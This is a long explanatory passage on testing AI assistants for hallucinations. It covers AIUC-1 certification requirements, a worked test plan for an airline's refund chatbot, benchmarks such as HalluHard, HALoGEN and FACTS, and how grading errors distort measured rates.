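| D002, outside testing | Appoint outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months, with scope and methods "based on risk taxonomy" | The definition, benchmark, number of questions and pass mark |
| E003, failure plan | Plan for hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss, and name the people responsible | How large a loss is substantial |

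The taxonomy determines what the internal and outside testers look for, the failure plan covers what they miss, and C001 requires the company to update the taxonomy after incidents. These requirements therefore depend mostly on the taxonomy, yet C001's examples of risk don't include hallucination. They are distressed or angry responses, high-risk advice, offensive content, bias and deception, followed by uses such as legal recommendations and financial advice. An earlier release, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Define AI risk taxonomy*, did include "hallucinated outputs" as a category. Under the current wording, a company could copy the examples, formally satisfy C001 and leave its outside tester with no hallucination category to base the test's scope on. A careful tester would notice the gap, because D002 still requires the test.

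Two testers could both satisfy D002 as written and correctly report very different hallucination rates. Suppose one takes 50 questions from the airline's help page, counts only contradictions and finds one false reply, a rate of 2%. The other asks 1,000 questions about unusual tickets, counts unsupported claims too and finds 140 false replies, a rate of 14%. In the earlier release, the evidence that myctrl.tools lists for D002 is a report with the taxonomy tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for fixes. Such a report would at least let a reader see why the two rates differ, which a buyer couldn't tell from the certificate alone.

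The safeguards in D001 flag uncertain answers, which turns some confident errors into hedged ones, and D002 doesn't settle whether hedged errors count as hallucinations.

By contrast, C010, the requirement for outside testing of harmful outputs, gives an example of a benchmark: ToxiGen, a public collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. There is a reasonable case for treating the two requirements differently, because a slur is harmful on any company's website, while the correct refund limit differs between airlines. A single pass mark would also make little sense for a standard that covers coding tools and legal assistants as well as customer service.

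A standard can require a company to set its own pass mark. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a European document, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels. AIUC recommends much the same to banks. Its list of evidence that a bank might keep for a high-risk system includes acceptance criteria, along with test conditions, benchmarks and limitations. D002 itself mentions only scope, methods, results and follow-up.

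The same advice gives a useful example of a complete chain from risk to decision, in which the risk is that an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The control objective is that the agent uses only approved tools within its limits, and the evidence includes its settings and logs. An outside tester then tries to make the agent break those limits. The final report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, any retest and the remaining risk, and the bank, rather than the tester, decides whether that risk is tolerable. A company could run its D002 test this way, but the standard doesn't require it to.

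Public announcements give even less detail. In August 2026 the accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certificate for its agent platform aIQ Capture after "more than 900 technical tests including hallucinations". KPMG didn't say in the announcement how many of these tests concerned hallucinations, how the testers defined them or how many the platform produced.

### Who assesses, tests and certifies

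Accredited outside auditors currently assess a company's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the material. The outside expert in D002 therefore appears to be AIUC itself in most cases. Schellman describes itself as the first authorised auditor, and Sensiba (2026) announced its own accreditation in November. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, joined AIUC in a new certification in October. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) says the certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used report on a service company's general controls.

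AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in the adoption of outside assurance. It said that certificates should inform an institution's judgement and never replace it. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could produce "correlated false confidence", a warning that applies to AIUC as much as to anyone else.

The security executive Lenny Zeltser gives reasons for caution in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The company seeking the certificate also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify, with which tools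 and data. An airline could submit its simple baggage assistant and leave out the one that answers refund questions.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives AIUC the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the claims. If a separate insurer bears most of the losses, the incentive is weaker, though a bad year would still damage AIUC's reputation and its relations with that insurer. Small errors create even less pressure, because a lost $400 refund will rarely lead to an insurance claim.

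None of this is evidence that AIUC's tests are lax. The concern is greater for hallucinations than for, say, encryption, because D002 leaves many choices open and the organisation making those choices benefits when companies sign up. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. Buyers concerned about hallucinations should also ask for the definition of hallucination, the test questions and the pass mark.

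### A broader list and narrower questions

C001 encourages companies to align their taxonomy with outside frameworks. An obvious candidate is NIST's 2024 *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), which lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. These include data privacy, harmful bias, information security and confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination. A company that starts from this list is less likely to overlook hallucination than one that starts from C001's examples.

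The profile also separates the false statement from the customer's trust in it, listing excessive reliance on AI under "human-AI configuration". A customer who misses a deadline because they trusted a chatbot's wrong answer is affected by both risks. The airline can act on either, by making the answers more accurate or by showing the policy next to each answer. The single entry "confabulation" is too coarse for writing test questions, because it doesn't distinguish a wrong fee from an invented web page, or a delayed refund from a lost one. Some of the profile's suggested actions are more specific, such as verifying the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during use. The profile also cautions against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests, but it doesn't prescribe a number of questions or a tolerated hallucination rate.

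Norman, Rivera and Hughes take the opposite starting point, pairing a taxonomy of hallucinations with questions about particular fields. They insist on getting help from experts early, which makes sense once one tries to turn a category into questions. Given the category "false deadline", a language model will readily produce twenty versions of "How long do I have to claim a refund?" An airline refund clerk might suggest a ticket that the airline reissued after a schedule change, because customers often don't know which of the two issue dates counts. The clerk can also spot a reference answer that follows the written policy but not the way the airline applies it.

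They also want such benchmarks to be repeatable and open. D002 requires repeated testing, but it doesn't require anyone to reuse the same questions or publish them. Publishing all the questions would let a developer adjust the assistant to pass them. The airline could instead publish its method with a sample of the questions, so that outsiders can judge the test, and keep the rest private.

### A plan for the airline's assistant

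The table below is a small plan of this kind, with invented figures. The rows are content types, and the columns show how much harm a false answer would do if a customer believed it. A minor error wastes time, a moderate one causes a cost or delay that the airline can put right, and a major one makes the customer lose money or a right that is hard to recover. Each cell gives an example error, the reference, the number of questions and the tolerated rate, which is the largest acceptable share of false answers.

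| Error type | Minor | Moderate | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Limit too short, but the customer still has time. Current policy; 30 questions; 10% | Wrong form or document requested. Current policy; 60 questions; 5% | Deadline too late, or a valid claim turned away. Current policy and ticket date; 300 questions; 1% |
| Figures | Fee wrong by a few dollars. Fee table; 30 questions; 10% | Refund overstated, but corrected before the customer cancels. Fare rules; 60 questions; 5% | Full refund promised, so the customer cancels a non-refundable ticket. Fare rules; 300 questions; 1% |
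| Names and contacts | Wrong name for a department. Staff directory; 30 questions; 10% | Claim sent to the wrong office. Staff directory; 60 questions; 5% | Phone number that belongs to a stranger. Staff directory; 300 questions; 1% |
| Citations | Link to an irrelevant page. List of live pages; 30 questions; 10% | Invented rule number in a dispute. Current policy; 60 questions; 5% | None: the tester counts the false claim itself under its own type |

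The plan has 1,260 questions, 900 of them in the major column. The question counts are roughly the smallest that could show with 95% confidence that each error rate is within its tolerated limit, and they are enough only if the assistant makes no errors.

In the policy row, the severity of a wrong answer depends on the customer's circumstances. Suppose the assistant says customers have 14 days to claim a refund when the limit is 30. The error is minor for a customer who bought a ticket yesterday and hurries unnecessarily, but major for one who bought it three weeks ago and gives up a valid claim. Each question therefore has to include the customer's circumstances so that the tester can grade severity, for example "I bought my ticket 20 days ago. Can I still get a refund?"

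The Air Canada ruling justifies rating false deadlines as major. Jake Moffatt paid full fare because of the chatbot's false answer, which the tribunal treated as negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was on its website, and the chatbot's reply did link to that page. The tribunal answered that a customer has no reason to know that one part of the site is accurate and another isn't. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions.

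Although the damages were modest and a small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, the error belongs in the major column because Moffatt discovered it after the trip, when only a legal claim could recover the money. D001 recommends citations as a safeguard, but a correct link beneath a false deadline didn't protect Air Canada from liability, so a correct citation shouldn't move an error to a lower column.

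A tolerated rate needs a reason too. One way to find it is to start from the loss that the airline would accept:

tolerated rate = acceptable yearly loss ÷ (questions per year × average loss per false answer)

Suppose customers ask 20,000 questions a year in the major policy cell, and one in ten false answers costs the customer a $400 refund, for an average loss of $40 per false answer. If the airline will accept $8,000 a year in these losses, the tolerated rate is 8,000 ÷ (20,000 × 40), or 1%. At that rate, the airline accepts 200 false answers and 20 lost refunds a year. A manager who finds 20 too many can set a lower rate, but not zero, because no finite number of test questions can show that an assistant never errs. The "one in ten" is probably the least reliable figure, and the airline would have to estimate it from complaints and claims.

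The airline should judge each cell separately, because a low overall rate can hide a failure in one cell. If the assistant gave 12 false answers in the major policy cell and none anywhere else, its overall rate would be 12 in 1,260, or just under 1%. The rate in that cell would be 12 in 300, or 4%, which is four times the tolerated level.

### Planted errors and real ones

A plan like this finds the errors that somebody thought to list. *HalluPeer* (September 2026) warns against relying on such lists. It inserted examples of error types from a taxonomy into peer reviews (the reports that scientists write on one another's papers) and trained a detector on the results. When the detector was run on real reviews, checks confirmed only 11 of 200 flagged passages (5.5%) as hallucinations.

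One possible explanation is that real errors don't look much like planted ones. Planted errors tend to be clear examples of their type, while real errors can be partial, vague or mixed with opinion. The detector may have learned to recognise features specific to planted errors.

Another explanation is that real errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 passages contain a hallucination. A detector that catches 45 of them but also flags 8% of the 9,950 sound passages will raise 796 false alarms, so only 45 of its 841 flags, about 5%, will be correct. That is close to *HalluPeer*'s 11 in 200, or 5.5%, even though this hypothetical detector catches 90% of hallucinations. *HalluPeer*'s count fits either explanation. The 5.5% is also not the hallucination rate of peer reviews, because the detector had flagged all 200 passages, and they don't show how many hallucinations it missed.

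The airline's plan has a version of both problems, although it uses the taxonomy to write questions rather than to plant errors. By design, 71% of its questions are ones where a false answer would do major harm, while real customers probably ask far more about small matters. The airline can use the rate in each cell to judge whether the assistant is fit for that kind of question, but it can't use the 1,260 results together to estimate how often customers receive false answers. The list of risks may also be incomplete. An assistant could pass every cell and still invent a voucher scheme, because the list has no row for offers.

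A modest remedy is to add perhaps 200 real customer questions, drawn at random and not sorted in advance, and have the grader record any false claim that fits none of the rows. If the grader finds invented vouchers, the airline can add a row for them before the next test.

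## Choosing the system, the tasks and the questions

The airline's plan sets how many questions to ask about each kind of error. The testers must also decide which version of the assistant to test, which settings and languages to use, and whether to ask follow-up questions. These choices, together with the tasks and the kinds of user, make up the test scope, the range of conditions a result applies to. A model's hallucination rate can be several times higher under one scope than under another.

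### The version and the software around it

OpenAI's announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 initially gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but the company had changed it to 2% by the time most people could open the page. *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that relays a Fortune report, traces the change through archived copies of the page, which showed 4.2% at 3:11 p.m. Eastern time and 2% at 5:20 p.m. Four other scores had also changed. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one moment in its training), the test software and how testers run it. The spokesperson said the company had corrected the figures to give its best estimate of the performance available to users.

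A two-point drop would barely matter to a score of 80%, but it nearly halves a hallucination rate of 4.2%. A buyer who compares one model's 2% rate with another's 3% therefore needs to know which checkpoint and software produced each figure.

The test software, often called a harness, passes questions to the model and controls what it can use to answer, such as tools or notes from earlier steps. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzles and doesn't measure hallucination, but hallucination tests need a harness too. The airline's equivalent is the product itself, with its search, instructions and safeguards, so the airline's testers should send questions through the same chat window that customers use.

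### Search, follow-ups and subject in HalluHard

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) ran one set of opening questions under many conditions, so their results show how much each condition matters. The set has 950 questions: 250 on law, 250 on research papers, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions concern papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half concern obscure papers with 5 to 30. The papers and guidelines are old enough that they could have been in the models' training data. One coding question asks for five libraries in the programming language Scala that do a particular networking job, which could lead a model that can name only three real ones to invent the rest.

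After the model answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, as an interested user might. It does this twice, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each subject except coding, and sampled five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. An automatic grader looked up the cited sources, reading the full text where it could. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the cited source didn't exist or didn't support it.

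Code rarely comes with citations, so the grader checked each coding reply as a whole and failed it if it contained even one installation command, package or function that doesn't exist. The percentages below are therefore shares of claims for the first three subjects but shares of replies for coding.

| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
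| GPT-5-nano | No | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5 | No | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | No | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Developers have released newer models since this paper came out in February 2026, so the table is a better guide to the effect of each condition than to current products.

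Search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2-thinking by about 16 percentage points. But with search on, Opus 4.5 hallucinated slightly more on coding and GPT-5.2-thinking slightly more on law. Both increases are small enough to be chance, given the number of claims and replies behind them, whereas the six improvements range from about 12 to 56 points. Someone who tested only Opus 4.5 on coding, or only GPT-5.2-thinking on law, would have found no benefit from search.

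Search reduces how often a model invents sources much more than how often it misreports real ones. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 cited a wrong or non-existent source for 38.6% of claims without search and 7.0% with it. For GPT-5.2-thinking, the same figure fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but even with search, 51.6% of its claims contained something that the cited source didn't support. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often and research papers less often than GPT did, which may explain why Claude's claims were easier to support.

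None of these figures measures the share of claims that are false, because a true statement with the wrong citation also counts as a hallucination. A model without search has to recall both the fact and its source from memory, which few users would ask of it. The task and the choice of subjects explain much of why the rates are so high. Fan and colleagues note that rates for the GPT-5 family can be as low as about 1% without search on LongFact, an older benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics. The models in that family had rates of about 65% to 85% on HalluHard.

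The averages also need careful reading, because they give each subject equal weight and combine shares of claims with shares of replies. A law firm choosing between the two models with search on would find them nearly equal on legal questions (33.0% and 35.6%), although their averages are eight percentage points apart.

#### Later answers in a conversation

In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. The model's earlier answers are part of its input when it writes the next one, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later. In coding, rates fell. Those conversations tended to start with a request to build something and narrow to a single function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to fabricate. A test with only one question per conversation would therefore have understated the hallucination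 rate in law and overstated it in coding.

Because each follow-up depends on the previous answer, two models that start with the same question soon face different ones, which makes the comparison less fair. The airline's testers could write the follow-ups in advance, which would make the comparison fairer but the conversations less natural. Either way, they should include follow-ups, because a customer who hears "90 days" may well ask whether that applies to a reissued ticket, and an assistant that has already given the wrong limit is likely to base its next answer on that error.

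#### Reasoning effort and model size

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer chooses how much of it to allow. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Turning reasoning on lowered the rate considerably, but adding more had no consistent effect. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three of its settings, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better on average than its ordinary one. One reason may be that models write longer answers when they reason more. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with reasoning off and 920 at high effort, and each extra citation could be wrong. The temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each word is, hardly affected the rates.

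Smaller models consistently did worse than larger ones in the same family. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, had an average hallucination rate of 79.5%, against 60.0% for Opus 4.5. Small models are cheaper and faster, which makes them attractive for customer service, so an airline whose assistant runs on the smallest model in a family shouldn't rely on a rate published for the largest.

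### Where questions with known answers come from

HalluHard depends on sources that a grader can look up. Other benchmarks use other methods to establish the right answer, and each method misses different kinds of error.

The simplest test is a fixed list of factual questions with short answers, and OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, is a well-known example. Grading is easy because every question has one indisputable answer. But a public list can end up in the training data of later models, which then reproduce the answers from memory. Suppose a model gets 10% of new questions wrong, but 30% of a benchmark's questions have leaked into its training data and it answers all of those correctly. Its measured rate will be 10% of the remaining 70%, or 7%, and a developer could mistake the lower rate for progress.

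Fixed answers also go out of date. SimpleQA avoids this by requiring that "reference answers should not change over time", which suits birthplaces and battle dates but excludes refund limits, fees and most other things customers ask an airline. An easy list also stops being useful once models do well on it. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% on SimpleQA with web search, while the benchmark's own estimated error rate is about 3%. More than half of the remaining 4.9% could therefore be mistakes in the reference answers.

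#### Fresh questions and invented names

A tester can avoid leaked questions by generating new ones for each test. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues had a language model write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, and anyone who repeats the test can generate a different 5,000. GPT-4o declined to answer about 4% of them and got 45% of the rest wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, declined 57% and got 27% of the rest wrong. Llama made fewer errors but also answered fewer questions correctly, about 32% of the total compared with 53% for GPT-4o. HalluLens has a similar task for long answers, in which the grader checks individual claims against Wikipedia.

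New questions can be about facts the model has already seen. HalluLens deliberately uses Wikipedia pages that may have appeared many times in training, because it defines extrinsic hallucination by what is in the training data. Fan and colleagues object that a model can learn about a subject from many other sources, so an answer that disagrees with Wikipedia may still match its training data. Generated questions can also be ambiguous or have wrong reference answers, so the tester has to check each new batch.

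HalluLens also asks about things that don't exist. It combines parts of real names into plausible names for species or medicines, or makes up businesses and products. The model should respond that it has no information about the thing, and any details it gives must be invented. A tester can write as many of these questions as needed without a reference document. For the airline, a tester might ask, "How do I get a refund on a SkyReturn voucher?" when the airline has never issued one.

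A low hallucination rate on questions about invented names is only weak evidence of a low rate on real ones. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, using the same wording for made-up items and real but obscure ones. Models tended to decline the questions about made-up items and guess at the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains just enough about obscure items to prompt a guess, but nothing about invented ones. An assistant could therefore reject every invented voucher and still give a wrong answer about a rarely used fare.

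#### Supplied documents

An assistant that answers from company documents can be tested by giving the model a document and checking whether its answer stays within it. The tester knows exactly what information the model had, and nothing goes out of date, because the document is the reference. Fan and colleagues argue, however, that this partly measures how well a model follows the instruction to use only the document. A model that adds a true fact from its training has disobeyed that instruction, which isn't quite the same as making something up. If the tester supplies the right document, the test also skips the search for it, where many of a deployed system's errors begin.

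The airline's testers can test the search too by putting their questions to the whole assistant. They can ask questions that the policy covers, questions that it doesn't, and send messages meant to push the assistant into an error, such as "Your colleague on the phone told me I have 90 days. Please confirm that in writing."

The testers should report a separate rate for each of these three kinds. An assistant that declines every question would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones and be useless on the others, and a combined rate would hide this. The rate for attempts to mislead the assistant depends heavily on how ingenious the testers are. A rate of 5% means that 5% of the testers' attempts worked, and a more determined customer might succeed more often.

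#### Artificial worlds

The last method, which Liu and colleagues' framework allows, is to build a small simulated world in which a computer tracks everything. *HalluWorld* (2026) includes a set of tasks in such a world, laid out on a grid. Details of a newly created grid cannot have leaked into training data, and nobody can dispute where an object is.

Even in such a tidy setting, a single model's rate can vary widely. *HalluWorld* reports separate results for 12 hard combinations of a puzzle level and a way of writing the grid out as text. OpenAI's o3 averaged 15.5%, with a rate of zero on two combinations and 31.2% on another. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning averaged 19.5% and ranged from zero to 46.7%. The averages of the best seven models were within five percentage points of one another, so the measured rate depended far more on the combination than on which of these models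 was tested.

The drawback is that the grid test is far from ordinary use. A model that loses track of a grid may also lose track of a long conversation or a web page, which would matter for agents. But the test would not show whether the model knows the refund rules for a reissued ticket.

### One benchmark split by task

Since each method misses something, Google combined several in its FACTS suite, released in December 2025. Its four parts test factual answers from memory, with web search, with a supplied document, and about images. The overall score is the plain average of the four. Hacks/Hackers summed up the launch results in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* as the best models getting facts wrong about a third of the time. That matches the top score of 68.8%, from Gemini 3 Pro, but the scores on each part are more informative than the average. The table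 compares Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor at the suite's launch, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from memory | 63.2% | 76.4% |
| Questions with web search | 63.9% | 83.8% |
| Answers from a supplied document | 74.2% | 69.0% |
| Questions about images | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Average | 62.1% | 68.8% |

The newer model improved by nearly seven points on average, and all of the improvement came from memory and search. It was slightly worse with images and five points worse with supplied documents. A company whose assistant answers only from its own policies would have read the average as a reason to upgrade, when the one relevant part of the benchmark pointed the other way. (Both models are now old, and their successors may have a different pattern.)

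A model can lose a point by declining to answer or leaving out an essential fact, without saying anything false, so subtracting these scores from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate. "Wrong a third of the time" may therefore include responses that contain no false statements.

Google keeps some of the benchmark's questions private, which helps protect them from leaking into other developers' training data. Google also made the benchmark, and its own model led the results. There is no sign that it favoured its model, but outsiders can't inspect the private questions to see whether they happen to suit one developer's products.

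### Languages

Testing the airline's assistant in English gives little evidence of how it will answer a customer who writes in Bengali. The model has probably seen less Bengali than English text in training, and the search may fail to match a Bengali question with a policy written in English. Even if the search finds the right page, the model still has to translate it, and could turn "within 30 days of issue" into "within 30 days of travel".

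Testers can separate the effect of language from the effect of subject by asking the same questions in both languages and comparing each pair of answers. If the assistant gets 4 of 300 deadline questions wrong in English and 24 wrong in Bengali, the rates are 1.3% and 8%. If only one in every 20 customer questions were in Bengali, the overall rate would be about 1.7%, which would hide most of that gap.

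Translated questions tend to be cleaner than real ones. Customers may write Bengali in Latin letters or mix two languages in a sentence, for example by using the English word "refund" in a Bengali message. A Bengali speaker should therefore write part of the set from scratch. They should also check some of the grading, because the grader may be weaker in Bengali too, and a difference in the measured rates could then come from the grader rather than the assistant.

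### Questions chosen because models fail them

Benchmark questions need to be hard enough to show differences between good models. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, publishes a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when they summarise documents. It replaced its documents and updated its method because so many models had bunched together at the top. The old and new rates come from different tests, so a model whose rate rose after the change didn't necessarily get worse.

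Some benchmarks select questions based on the errors of particular models. OpenAI collected SimpleQA's questions by looking for ones that GPT-4 got wrong. The 12 hard combinations in *HalluWorld* are those on which at least five models had a rate of 20% or more. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers performance in cases that users had flagged. These are reasonable ways to find weaknesses or check whether a new model has fixed old ones, but they don't estimate how often an ordinary user will get a false answer, because the selection removed most of the questions that models answer correctly.

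Selecting questions that one model got wrong can also distort comparisons, because those questions will be harder for that model than for a rival with different gaps in its knowledge. If a tester uses the same results to choose the questions and to report the rate, the rate will also be too high, since some questions were included only because a model happened to get them wrong that time.

#### Weighting by actual use

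When a test contains easy and hard questions in the wrong proportions, the tester can correct for it. The method is to compute a rate for each group and weight it by that group's share of real questions:

rate in use = (share of easy questions × rate on easy) + (share of hard questions × rate on hard)

Suppose the airline compares two assistants on 1,000 questions. It makes 800 of them hard questions about reissued tickets, group bookings and missed connections, because it expects the assistants to have trouble with these. Its records show that only 5% of customers' questions are of this kind.

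| | Share of test | Share of real questions | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 20% | 95% | 1% false | 3% false |
| Hard questions | 80% | 5% | 20% false | 10% false |
| Rate in the test | | | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| Estimated rate in use | | | 1.95% | 3.35% |

Assistant A's rate in the test is nearly twice B's, but customers would get fewer false answers from A. The airline might still prefer B. In 1,000 real questions, A would give about 10 false answers to hard questions and B about 5. If a false answer costs a customer an average of $40 on a hard question and $1 on an easy one, customers would lose about $410 with A and $230 with B.

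The weights are accurate only if the records they come from are, and they will shift if the airline changes its fares or a storm cancels a weekend of flights. Two groups may also be too few. If "hard" covers both group bookings, which the assistant handles well, and reissued tickets, which it handles poorly, the estimate will be wrong unless the test contains the two in the same proportions as real traffic.

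Weighting doesn't correct the bias in a group of questions that testers kept because a model had failed them. Suppose the airline put 10,000 real customer questions to its old assistant, which got 200 (2%) wrong, and the testers kept only those 200. A new assistant then gets 60 of them wrong. Its 30% error rate looks alarming, but the old assistant's rate on the same questions was 100%. The 60 errors are 0.6% of the original 10,000 questions, but that isn't the new assistant's everyday rate either, because it may also fail some of the 9,800 questions that the old one got right.

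To find out, the testers need a random sample of the discarded questions. If the new assistant gets 10 of 1,000 such questions wrong, or 1%, it would probably get about 98 of the 9,800 wrong. Adding the 60 gives 158 errors in 10,000, or roughly 1.6%. A test built only from past failures would miss the estimated 98 errors, more than half of the total, because the old assistant had answered those questions correctly.

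## Deciding whether an answer is false

Once the airline's testers have collected the assistant's replies, a grader has to decide which are false. For a question with a one-word answer, this takes a single comparison. A paragraph about refunds may contain a dozen claims, and the grader can make mistakes when separating the claims, finding evidence, or comparing the claims with the evidence. If the assistant is rarely wrong, the grader's mistakes can affect the measured hallucination rate more than the assistant's do.

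### From a reply to a verdict

The grader first splits the reply into claims. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "it arrives within seven working days" becomes "the refund arrives within seven working days". Each claim must also keep its conditions and hedges. Suppose the assistant writes, "If we cancelled your flight, you can probably still claim after 30 days." A careless split produces "You can claim after 30 days", which is false for most customers and isn't what the assistant said. A person can catch such errors by comparing a sample of the extracted claims with the original replies.

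Next, the grader looks for evidence, in this case the passage of the refund policy that covers the claim. If it misses that passage, a true claim will look unsupported. It then compares the claim with the evidence and marks it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

Finally, the tester combines the verdicts. Under one common rule, a reply fails if any claim in it fails, so small grading errors add up quickly. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of sound claims, a reply whose 20 claims are all sound has only a 36% chance of passing (0.95^20, assuming the errors are independent).

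### Nine tasks, nine checkers

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) automated these steps for 10,923 prompts in nine kinds of task. Each kind has its own method of extracting claims and its own verifier, the program or model that checks them. The study collected about 150,000 replies from 14 models. The table gives the results for GPT-4, one of the best. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages illustrate the method and don't describe current products.

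| Task | What the verifier checks | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Whether each imported package is in the Python package index | 4% of packages failed |
| Summarising | Whether the article supports each fact, according to GPT-3.5 | 3% of facts failed |
| Simplifying a text | The same, against the original text | 5% of facts failed |
| Biographies | Each fact, using an older tool called FActScore | 13% of facts failed |
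| Yes-or-no questions with reasons | The answer, against the known one | 86% of answers failed |
| Counting and listing | Each item, against a fixed list | 63% of items failed |
| References for a false claim | Whether each title is in the Semantic Scholar index | Answered 48% of requests; 33% of titles failed |
| Meetings between people who never overlapped | Whether the reply confirms the meeting, according to Llama 2 70B | Answered almost none |
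| Requests for more items than exist | Whether the model refuses, and whether each item qualifies | Answered 39% of requests; 65% of items failed |

In the last three tasks, the model should refuse. The percentages of failed claims are averages over the replies in which the model did answer.

Looking up a package is about as objective as grading gets, yet it can still raise false alarms. One of the names that failed was "rest_framework", which programmers really do import, but from a package that the index lists as "djangorestframework". The check on references has the opposite weakness, because a real paper passes even if it has nothing to do with the claim. (HalluHard's grader goes further and reads the cited source.)

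The yes-or-no questions have a different problem, which is that the correct answer is always "yes" for one group of questions and always "no" for the other two. RedPajama 3B, a small model that did far worse than GPT-4 on summaries and biographies, had the lowest failure rate on these questions, at 39%. That may reflect a tendency to give one answer more than knowledge of prime numbers or senators.

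Ravichander and colleagues also compared three of the model-based verifiers with their own judgements, using 100 claims for each task. The verifiers agreed with them on 91% of claims for summaries, 92% for simplified texts and 83% for the impossible meetings. The 9% disagreement on summaries is three times GPT-4's measured rate of 3%. Llama 3 70B scored 2% on the same task, but the grader is too imprecise to show that it was the better model.

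The errors in summaries may also have become harder to see. When Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 errors by the more capable models, 83% misused material from the article and 17% added something from outside it. In the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, most errors were additions. A name that doesn't appear in the article is probably easier to notice than a wrong relationship between two names that do.

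### People, programs and models as graders

Norman and colleagues define a hallucination as an unqualified statement that a human expert judges to be incoherent, incorrect or unverified. Experts can notice errors that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and expensive, so they usually grade only a few hundred replies. Many testers therefore have experts write the reference answers and use software to grade the replies. For *PS-HalluBench* (2026), a set of 200 questions about electrical power systems, two of the researchers prepared the answers independently and cross-checked them, and programs computed the numerical ones.

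Reference answers are worth checking carefully, because a wrong one misleads every grader that uses it. Bang and colleagues found inaccurate answers in TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions.

The cheapest grader is a program that looks for an exact match. It costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same text. It suits fees, phone numbers and links, but it will reject "thirty days" if the reference is "30 days", unless the tester lists both. It can also accept a false reply that contains the reference answer, such as "You don't have 30 days, you have 90."

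#### Trained classifiers and Vectara's leaderboard

A trained classifier for this task is a model built only to score how well a document supports a text. Vectara uses one called HHEM for its summarisation leaderboard. HHEM gives each summary a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The current dataset has more than 7,700 articles, which Vectara doesn't publish. They come from fields such as law, medicine, sport and finance, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara prompts the models it tests to use only the passage and not to infer anything, so even a sensible inference can count against them.

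If a model declines to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the hallucination rate and separately reports the share of articles the model summarised. In the first results on this dataset, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model in general, had 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%.

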